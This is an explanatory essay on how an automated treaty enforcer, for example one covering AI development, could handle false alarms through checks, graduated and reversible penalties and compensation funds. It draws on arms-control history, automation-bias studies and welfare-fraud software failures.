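A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent states often refuse too. In the earlier example, 80% of guilty states and 20% of innocent ones refused an inspection, so a refusal raised the odds of guilt from 2:1 to 8:1. If 60% of innocent states refused to protect unrelated military secrets, the odds would rise only to about 2.7:1, a 73% probability of guilt. Nobody has measured these rates for a treaty like the one between A and B, so an enforcer should give a refusal only modest weight.

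The treaty could instead make refusal a separate breach. The European court treated it this way in 2021, when it found that Russia had breached its duty to cooperate by withholding documents about its 2008 war with Georgia. Under a similar rule, B would face a limited penalty for keeping inspectors out of a test site, without anyone having to conclude that it had exploded a bomb there. The rule should apply only if there is evidence that B caused the obstruction, because if a sensor goes silent, C could have jammed it.

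## Checking an alarm before punishing

When the automated enforcer concludes that B has probably tested a nuclear weapon, the treaty can require a check before any penalty. A check brings in new information that could change the decision. Examples are inspecting the site and asking B for its own seismic records. An official who reads the enforcer's conclusion and approves it has not performed a check, unless the official has information the enforcer lacked.

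Suppose an alarm for a nuclear test is 45% likely to be real, and an official approves 98% of correct alarms and 95% of false ones. By Bayes' theorem, approval raises the probability only to about 46%. If inspectors find radioactive debris after 90% of real tests and 1% of innocent tremors, finding it raises the probability from 45% to about 99%. Human review was a real check on the American missile warnings of 1980, which officers rejected because they could consult the sensors directly.

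### Private talks between the parties

The easiest way to check an alarm is to ask the suspected government about it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss suspected breaches of their first agreements on nuclear arms. Each government sent a commissioner and advisers, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*, neither government could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed.

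A State Department history in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes a suspected Soviet violation. In 1973 American intelligence saw the Soviet Union building new silos at missile sites, although the two governments had agreed not to start building more missile launchers after July 1972. The Soviet commissioner said that the silos were hardened control posts. The United States gathered more intelligence, concluded that this explanation was true and closed the case in early 1977. An enforcer that only counted silos from above would have wrongly found a violation in 1973.

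The Soviet Union similarly complained that American crews were deliberately concealing missile silos by putting shelters of about 2,700 square feet over them during building work. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

The commission gave no verdicts, and some cases ended with the question of a violation unresolved. In 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, which could have been a banned test. The Soviet Union denied it, and soon afterwards the tracking stopped. The United States got what it wanted without proving a violation. A program that had to return "violation" or "no violation" could not have settled the matter that way.

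Some suspicions never reached Geneva because analysts checked them at home first. In 1975 the United States investigated whether Soviet lasers were blinding its satellites and found that the light had come from large fires along broken gas pipelines.

Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguous events before outsiders declared a violation. Privacy also made it harder for the public to judge whether their government was too lenient. The commission could help only if governments used it, and according to an April 1983 newspaper report in Papers Past, the Reagan administration was reluctant to take its latest complaints there and leaked some of them instead. The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute began that summer.

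### Clarification and inspection

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a member that suspects another of a violation "should, whenever possible," first try to clarify the matter, and the suspected member then has 48 hours to answer. This step is only recommended, so the accuser may request an inspection without it. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) notes that clarification has received far less attention than the sensors or the inspections.

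An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The suspected country cannot refuse. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and report within 25 days of the inspection's approval.

None of this is available until the treaty enters into force. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the nine states that still have to ratify it: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The test-ban organisation still practises inspections, and CTBTO (2026) reports that Namibia agreed to host a full practice inspection in 2026, the first since 2014.

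The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is in force, requires a vote to stop a challenge inspection rather than to approve it. If one member demands an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. B's friends would therefore need 31 council members to vote against an inspection to block it, whereas under the test-ban treaty they would need 22 to vote no or abstain.

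Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. A clean result would not fully clear the suspect, which might have moved the weapons before the inspectors came. An enforcer that requested inspections automatically would have no reputation to protect, but A and B would still have to accept the visits.

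### Three inspections or seven

Disagreement over the number of inspections helped defeat the first attempt at a complete test ban. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year on Soviet soil. The United States and Britain had first asked for about twenty and then lowered their demand to seven, as President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan told him in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

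The American figures had some technical basis. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the figure of twenty came from the idea of sampling 20% of unidentified seismic events. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, later expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year and thought intelligence might explain up to half of them.

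But the estimates did not determine the number of inspections. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, a Soviet diplomat asked Foster how extra seismic stations would change the quota. Foster doubted that any exact formula existed and said political judgements came into play. He also pointed out that a quota of three was in effect a quota of two for most of the year, because the United States would have to save one inspection for a surprise late in the year.

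A simple calculation shows how much depended on what each government feared. Suppose 25 suspicious events remain each year, inspectors choose among them at random, and they always recognise a nuclear test when they visit one:

| Secret tests among the 25 events | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 6 | 58% | 90% |

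Neither quota would reliably catch a single test. Seven inspections would probably catch a series of six tests, about the number American scientists thought they needed to develop one new type of weapon. Foster's staff accepted that the Soviet Union could probably hide one or a few tests, but not a meaningful series. Real inspectors would have done better than these figures suggest, because they would have visited the most suspicious events first.

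Each visit also posed a risk to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and warns that seeking more assurance when monitoring AI may also expose valuable secrets.

The two sides also misunderstood each other. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused all inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not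 the underground tests that would have required inspections.

An automated trigger would not remove this choice, because A and B would have the same argument about three or seven when they decided how sensitive to make it. Uppsala University (2026) proposes an AI treaty body with automatic triggers but leaves their calibration to later work.

### When a person only approves the output

Many proposals guard against false alarms by having a person make the final decision. But psychologists have found that people often accept a machine's advice even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias.

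In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. All of them had gauges that were always right. When the aid did not report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

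Training does not eliminate the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator a year earlier. A message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal, and every pilot who dealt with it shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. If an official reviewing an alarm about B can misremember evidence in the same way, a signed statement that the evidence was convincing is not very reliable.

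In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the result is suggestive at best of how a minister or a general would behave.

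Other experiments have not found the bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, they followed advice from either source more often when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. If officials do follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype, a reviewer in A who already distrusts B would be worst at catching false alarms about B.

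Time pressure and missing information probably matter as much as psychology. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile, but a person made the final decision to fire. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to trust the system and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace and had almost nothing to check the computer against.

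### Two systems that accused people automatically

Two governments have used software to accuse their own citizens on a large scale.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. When the figures disagreed, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding automatically. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

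Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made over about two years:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, human involvement made the odds of a correct finding about seven times higher. They may not have been, since staff may have received cases with better evidence. People still approved nearly 10,000 false accusations.

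The agency stopped letting software issue findings on its own in 2015, but did not finish its review until August 2017, when it said it was refunding about $21 million. A court approved a further $20 million settlement in 2024, more than ten years after the system started.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, depended on similar arithmetic. It divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, seemed to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The software would flag A$1,000 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the person had to disprove it.

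Officials had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to look further, for example by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt dropped that step, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing. The larger error was that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might not be, and the government conceded this in court in November 2019.

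By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Some of this would apply to states. Both systems treated grounds for inquiry as proof of guilt, and Michigan's also counted a failure to reply as proof. Each repeated one mistake thousands of times because it ran every case through the same faulty calculation. If a treaty enforcer misread one kind of mine blast, it would misread every blast of that kind, and B would appear to violate the treaty repeatedly.

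In some ways, countries can defend themselves better than unemployed workers in Michigan could. B has lawyers, scientists and satellites, and is unlikely to miss a questionnaire. It can also retaliate or leave the treaty. But B may have no court with power over the enforcer, as the workers had over the agency. A treaty enforcer would also lack the tens of thousands of findings from which Michigan could measure its error rate.

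### What waiting costs

The main argument against checking is that B may use the time to finish what it is doing. Waiting is worth it only if the check prevents more harm than the delay causes.

Suppose that letting a guilty B go unpunished does 100 units of harm, and punishing an innocent B does 900. An inspection finds debris after 90% of real tests and after 1% of innocent tremors. The table compares deciding at once with inspecting first:

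| Probability of a violation before the inspection | Best choice without inspecting | Expected harm of that choice | Expected harm if the enforcer follows the inspection, before counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Do nothing | 45 | 9 |
| 95% | Punish | 45 | 10 |
| 99% | Punish | 9 | 10 |

In each of the first two rows, the inspection prevents about 35 units of harm. The delay adds harm only if B is guilty and the inspectors find the violation. An innocent B gains nothing from the wait, and the table already counts the full harm of a missed violation. The inspection is therefore worthwhile at 45% if the delay would do less than about 88 units of harm, but at 95%, where the evidence is already stronger, only if it would do less than about 41.

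At 99%, the inspection is useless even if it takes no time, because the enforcer would punish B whatever the inspectors reported. If they found nothing, B would still be about 91% likely to be guilty, which is above the 90% threshold that these harms imply.

Now suppose the harm builds up evenly while B works on a weapon. Under the test-ban treaty's timetable, an inspection report would arrive about 29 days after a request. At 95%, waiting would be worthwhile if B's project needed more than about 71 days. A nuclear weapons programme usually takes years, so the wait would add little harm. If B could train a dangerous AI system in six weeks, the enforcer would do better to punish at once or find a faster check.

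Some checks are much faster. Within hours of the 1997 Kara Sea tremor, seismometers recorded a small aftershock in the same place. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* calls this characteristic of an earthquake. An enforcer that waited a day would have had that clue before accusing Russia. Requesting B's own records could take 48 hours.

Waiting can also destroy evidence. After 29 days, only about 2% of the xenon-133 from a nuclear test would remain. Inspectors can look instead for argon-37, a gas that neutrons from an underground explosion create in the surrounding rock. Its half-life is about 35 days, so more than half would remain. If B were guilty, it would still gain from stalling, so the treaty would need a deadline for access.

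The calculation changes if nearly all the harm comes at the end, as it might with a superweapon that is harmless until B completes it. Waiting for a check then does almost no harm if the check finishes while A can still act, but if it finishes even a day too late, A can't prevent most of the harm. The designers would have to estimate how close B was to completion, which is often unknown until the inspectors have done their check.

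## Penalties that can be limited, reversed or compensated

An enforcer that has to act before inspectors finish can limit the harm of a mistake by choosing a penalty it can undo. A penalty is graduated if it grows more severe in steps as the evidence gets stronger or the violation gets worse. It is reversible if the enforcer can end it and put the state back roughly where it was, and compensable if money can make up for what the state lost in the meantime.

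If the enforcer fines B by mistake, it can repay the fine with interest. If it bans B's exports, it can lift the ban, but by then some exporters will have gone bankrupt and some customers will have found other suppliers. Money can cover part of that loss, though A and B will probably disagree about how much. If it destroys a laboratory in an air strike, B can rebuild the laboratory, but the deaths of the people inside cannot be reversed or fully compensated.

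A refund also helps only if somebody discovers the mistake. Suppose wrongful sanctions do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, so the enforcer needs to be 90% sure of a violation before imposing sanctions, and a refund would compensate for 90% of the harm from wrongful ones. The threshold would fall to 47% if every mistake were discovered, but only to 83% if half were. Since B may never be able to prove its innocence, designers should not lower the threshold much because refunds are available.

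### The law on countermeasures

Under international law, a state that believes another has wronged it may take countermeasures. These are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, meant to make the other state comply. For example, state A might stop honouring a trade agreement with state B because B broke the test ban. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility and commentary.

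Before acting, A must call on B to comply, tell B what it has decided to do and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, and A must end it once B complies. If several measures would be effective, A should pick one that lets it resume its obligations afterwards. This duty is not absolute, because some side effects continue after any measure ends. The commentary adds that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not the purpose of countermeasures.

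The test of proportionality is rough, as two disputes show. In the 1970s France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This was economically harsher, but arbitrators accepted it because they also considered the principle at stake. They called their own assessment very approximate. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against Czechoslovakia, which had diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Hungary had broken its agreement, but the diversion deprived it of its fair share of the river. An enforcer could not calculate proportionality from rulings like these, so A and B would have to agree on a schedule of penalties.

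If state A takes countermeasures against state B and B turns out to have done nothing wrong, A has itself broken the law, even if it sincerely and reasonably believed B was at fault. If A acted on an enforcer's findings and 5% of them were wrong, A would be liable for the countermeasures it based on that 5%.

A treaty can replace most of these rules between its members. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, need its authorisation before suspending trade concessions in a dispute. If the treaty between A and B authorised automatic penalties but had no provision for errors, A could argue that it no longer acted at its own risk, and an innocent B might have nobody to claim compensation from.

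A can avoid the problem of mistakes by responding with retorsion, the legal term for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as ending voluntary aid. Retorsion breaks no obligation, so A does not have to prove that B did anything wrong, and it suits cases where the evidence is weak.

The commentary makes the conditions for countermeasures look more settled than they are. Chatham House notes that state practice and later court rulings have not clarified them in enough detail, and that governments and scholars are debating them again in relation to cyber operations.

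### A four-step ladder

The threshold formula gives a different threshold for each penalty. The second column of the ladder below uses invented ratios to compare the extra harm a step does to an innocent B with the harm of not taking that step against a guilty B.

| Step | Cost of a false positive, compared with a miss | Threshold | What an innocent B gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections and sensors | 0.1 times | 9% | Almost everything, if the treaty pays the costs |
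| Suspending B's treaty benefits | Equal | 50% | The benefits, but not the lost time |
| Trade sanctions | 9 times | 90% | Future trade, but not all past losses |
| Destroying a facility | 99 times | 99% | Very little |

When air samples confirm a seismic alarm, the alarm is 45% likely to be real, which justifies only the first step. Finding radioactive debris raises the probability to 98.7%, which is enough for sanctions but not quite enough for a strike. Finding none lowers it to about 8%, and the extra inspections should end as well.

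In the earlier example, sanctions followed every confirmed alarm, so B had a 5% chance of being sanctioned each year if it was honest and an 82% chance if it cheated. On the ladder, the inspection must also confirm the alarm, which cuts those chances to 0.05% and 73%. The ladder therefore makes wrongful sanctions about a hundred times less likely and still leads to sanctions against most cheaters, provided that the inspection's errors are independent of the earlier ones and the delay does little harm.

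### Why short penalties can sustain a treaty

Cartels face the same problem. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied firms that agree to restrict output but cannot see how much their rivals sell. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls when a rival cheats but also when customers buy less. In their model, the firms start a price war whenever the price drops below an agreed level, then return to cooperation after a fixed time. Porter had earlier found this pattern of high prices and price wars in a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

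No firm in the model cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand that no firm caused. The firms still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. But a war can be short, because it only has to cost a cheating firm more than the firm would gain by cheating.

To apply this to B, suppose the treaty is worth 10 units a year to it and a secret nuclear test would gain it 10 units once. After an alarm confirmed by air samples, B loses the treaty's benefits for a fixed period. Cheating raises B's chance of an alarm from 5% to 82%, so it adds 77% of the penalty to B's expected losses:

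| Length of suspension | Expected loss from cheating once | Is B deterred? | Share of time an honest B is suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.7 | No | 5% |
| 2 years | 15.4 | Yes | 9% |
| 10 years | 77 | Yes | 33% |
| Permanent | Far more than 10 | Yes | All of it, after about 20 years on average |

A two-year suspension is enough. A longer one adds nothing useful and loses more of the treaty's benefits, and with a permanent one, a false alarm eventually ends a treaty that nobody has broken.

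This does not fit easily with the ladder. If B is deterred, it is almost certainly innocent, so a threshold applied case by case would never allow the suspension. The suspension is worthwhile only because it affects what states do later. An inspection reduces the conflict. If B lost its benefits only after inspectors found debris, a two-year suspension would still deter it, and an honest B would spend about 0.1% of its time suspended.

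A wrongful penalty can also start a cycle of retaliation. Under tit for tat, each state copies what the other did last. If A wrongly penalises B, B penalises A in return, and the two can go on punishing each other indefinitely even though both want to cooperate. Generous tit for tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, sometimes lets an apparent offence pass. If each state ignores a third of apparent offences at random, one false alarm leads to two penalties on average before cooperation resumes, while a state that cheats still faces a two-thirds chance of a response.

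An automated enforcer could start such a chain if it treated B's response to a wrongful penalty as a new violation. The treaty could prevent this by letting B appeal and by not counting a limited response from B as a violation while the appeal is open.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The United Nations has already used a nearly automatic penalty. A 2015 deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and Security Council Resolution 2231 set out how they could return. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) explains that any participant in the deal could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

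This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally have blocked new sanctions, but this resolution would have continued sanctions relief, so vetoing it could only have helped bring the sanctions back.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. France said that Iran had stockpiled far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed and had restricted inspectors' access to important sites. On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions relief, five short of the nine votes needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for another six months also got four votes, according to the United Nations' *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

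A participant did not have to prove a violation to the Council before starting the procedure. The British ambassador said that a participant only had to notify the Council of an issue it believed was significant non-performance. The procedure also did not depend on the IAEA board's finding of non-compliance that June.

Russia argued that the three European governments had no right to begin the process because they had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments. China said that Council members disagreed too deeply for a rushed vote. Russia also held that the resolution and its restrictions would expire on 18 October 2025 (TASS, 2025). These objections were about who could start the procedure and how. An automated enforcer would face the same kind of dispute if its members disagreed about whether somebody had triggered it properly.

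The dispute continued after the sanctions returned. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Council never approved the members of a panel meant to monitor the sanctions, and that Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reports that the dispute had also left the Council without agreed committee leaders for the first eight months of the year. The sanctions remain in force, but Russia denies that they have any legal basis. The default rule restored them without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either country help enforce them.

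The sanctions are also much harder to lift than they were to restore, because lifting them takes a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. If the accusation had been false, Iran would have had no equally quick way to get them lifted. A and B could avoid this by giving every penalty an end date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it with fresh evidence.

### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

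Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose escalating penalties, up to military force. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft would ban large training runs under a coalition led by the United States and China, with governments rather than software making the decisions.

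If one member suspects another of a violation, the suspected state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The agreement's executive council can then order an inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and air strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members should try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first.

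The order of the steps is sensible, but an inspection needs consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text from If Anyone Builds It, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection.

The draft also sets no higher standard of proof for force than for milder steps. A member may take protective action on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. The member decides whether the evidence is credible, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. An alarm that is 45% likely to be real could reasonably count as credible evidence, although at that probability the ladder for A and B would allow only more inspections.

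Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could kill everyone, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence. If missing a real project were 100 times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold for a strike would be about a 1% chance that the project is real. Readers who think the danger is much smaller, or who expect a strike on a nuclear-armed state to start a nuclear war, will reach a much higher threshold. If such a war made a wrongful strike as bad as missing a real project, the threshold would be 50%.

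The legal basis for a strike is also doubtful. Countermeasures cannot include force, so the draft relies on self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, but the draft extends it to preventing a technology that might later be used or escape control.

A strike can also make it harder to find out whether it was justified. The Associated Press reports that UN inspectors have been unable to verify the state of Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Under the draft, members promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions. If the council later finds that a strike was unnecessary, it can act against the attacker, but neither the article on disputes nor the one on protective actions provides compensation for the victim.

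### Deposits and a compensation fund

A and B could arrange for compensation before anyone makes an accusation by each placing a deposit, or bond, in escrow, where a neutral bank holds it under agreed conditions. If the enforcer fined B, the bank could set aside the money without B's cooperation, hold it during an appeal period, and return it with interest if the finding proved wrong. B would not have to rely on A's goodwill for the refund.

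The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. With the ladder, cheating raises B's chance of a penalty by about 73 percentage points, so if a secret test were worth $5 billion to B, the deposit would need to be about $7 billion.

Escrow covers only the fine, so compensating B for the harm from sanctions would need a separate fund. Suppose a year of wrongful sanctions costs B $20 billion. If sanctions followed every confirmed alarm, an honest B would lose $1 billion a year on average. With the ladder, the average is $10 million, which the treaty's members could easily pay into a fund. They would also need to guarantee the full $20 billion, since the first error might come in the first year. Forgeries by C would add to these costs, and the members could try to recover the added amount from C.

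Hostile states have used escrow before, and the money already deposited proved more reliable than the promise to add more. In 1981, as part of the settlement that freed American hostages in Tehran, $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets went into an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims that a joint tribunal upheld. Iran had to top the account up whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so for years but stopped in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that it had broken this duty.

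States may be reluctant to deposit enough. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and a government that feared similar treatment would not want to leave billions abroad. Paying B more than sanctions cost it would also give B a reason to stage something suspicious and then prove its innocence. The fund should therefore pay no more than B's documented losses, and nothing if B caused the alarm on purpose.

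### Do mild penalties invite cheating?

A critic can object that a state with much to gain will not fear an inspection or a fine. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite years of UN sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A small fine can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to deter. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa. When six centres began fining parents who collected their children late, late pick-ups roughly doubled, apparently because parents treated the fine as the price of extra care.

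The objection holds for a penalty that stays mild however strong the evidence becomes. On the ladder, only the response to weak evidence is mild, and if B carries out a test, it still has a 73% chance of facing sanctions. To deter B, those sanctions must harm it about 1.4 times as much as the test would benefit it, compared with 1.3 times if sanctions followed every confirmed alarm. The designers can therefore make up for the deterrence lost through the inspection by making sanctions slightly heavier.

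Small violations are harder to deal with, because B could commit many that each lead only to a fine. The treaty can therefore move B up the ladder of penalties for each confirmed repeat. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation for generations often started with low penalties and raised them for repeat offenders. This system is easier to run in a village than between rival states, because villagers watch each other daily and have to go on living together.

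### When there is no time for a ladder

If B could finish a dangerous AI system before inspectors report, the enforcer's best option is a temporary hold, which stops the activity without deciding whether B is guilty. The law of countermeasures similarly lets a state freeze assets before giving notice, since the other state could otherwise empty its accounts.

Suppose monitored AI chips contain a mechanism that can pause them. Pausing 100,000 chips for a week, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $34 million, which a compensation fund could repay. The pause could start at a low threshold of evidence and end automatically unless inspectors found something. However, the mechanism would have to be in place beforehand, and C might try to trigger it. Money would not undo the damage if the chips were also running a hospital or an air-defence system.

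A hold does not affect chips that B has hidden. If B is days from completing a superweapon at a secret site, the only fast response may be to use force based on whatever evidence the enforcer already has.

The treaty can make that situation less likely by limiting what B may keep. Scher and colleagues recognise that their draft leaves existing AI chips in use, so a state that broke the agreement might move quickly. They estimate that if states instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would leave time for every step of the ladder, but A and B would also lose the peaceful uses of those chips.
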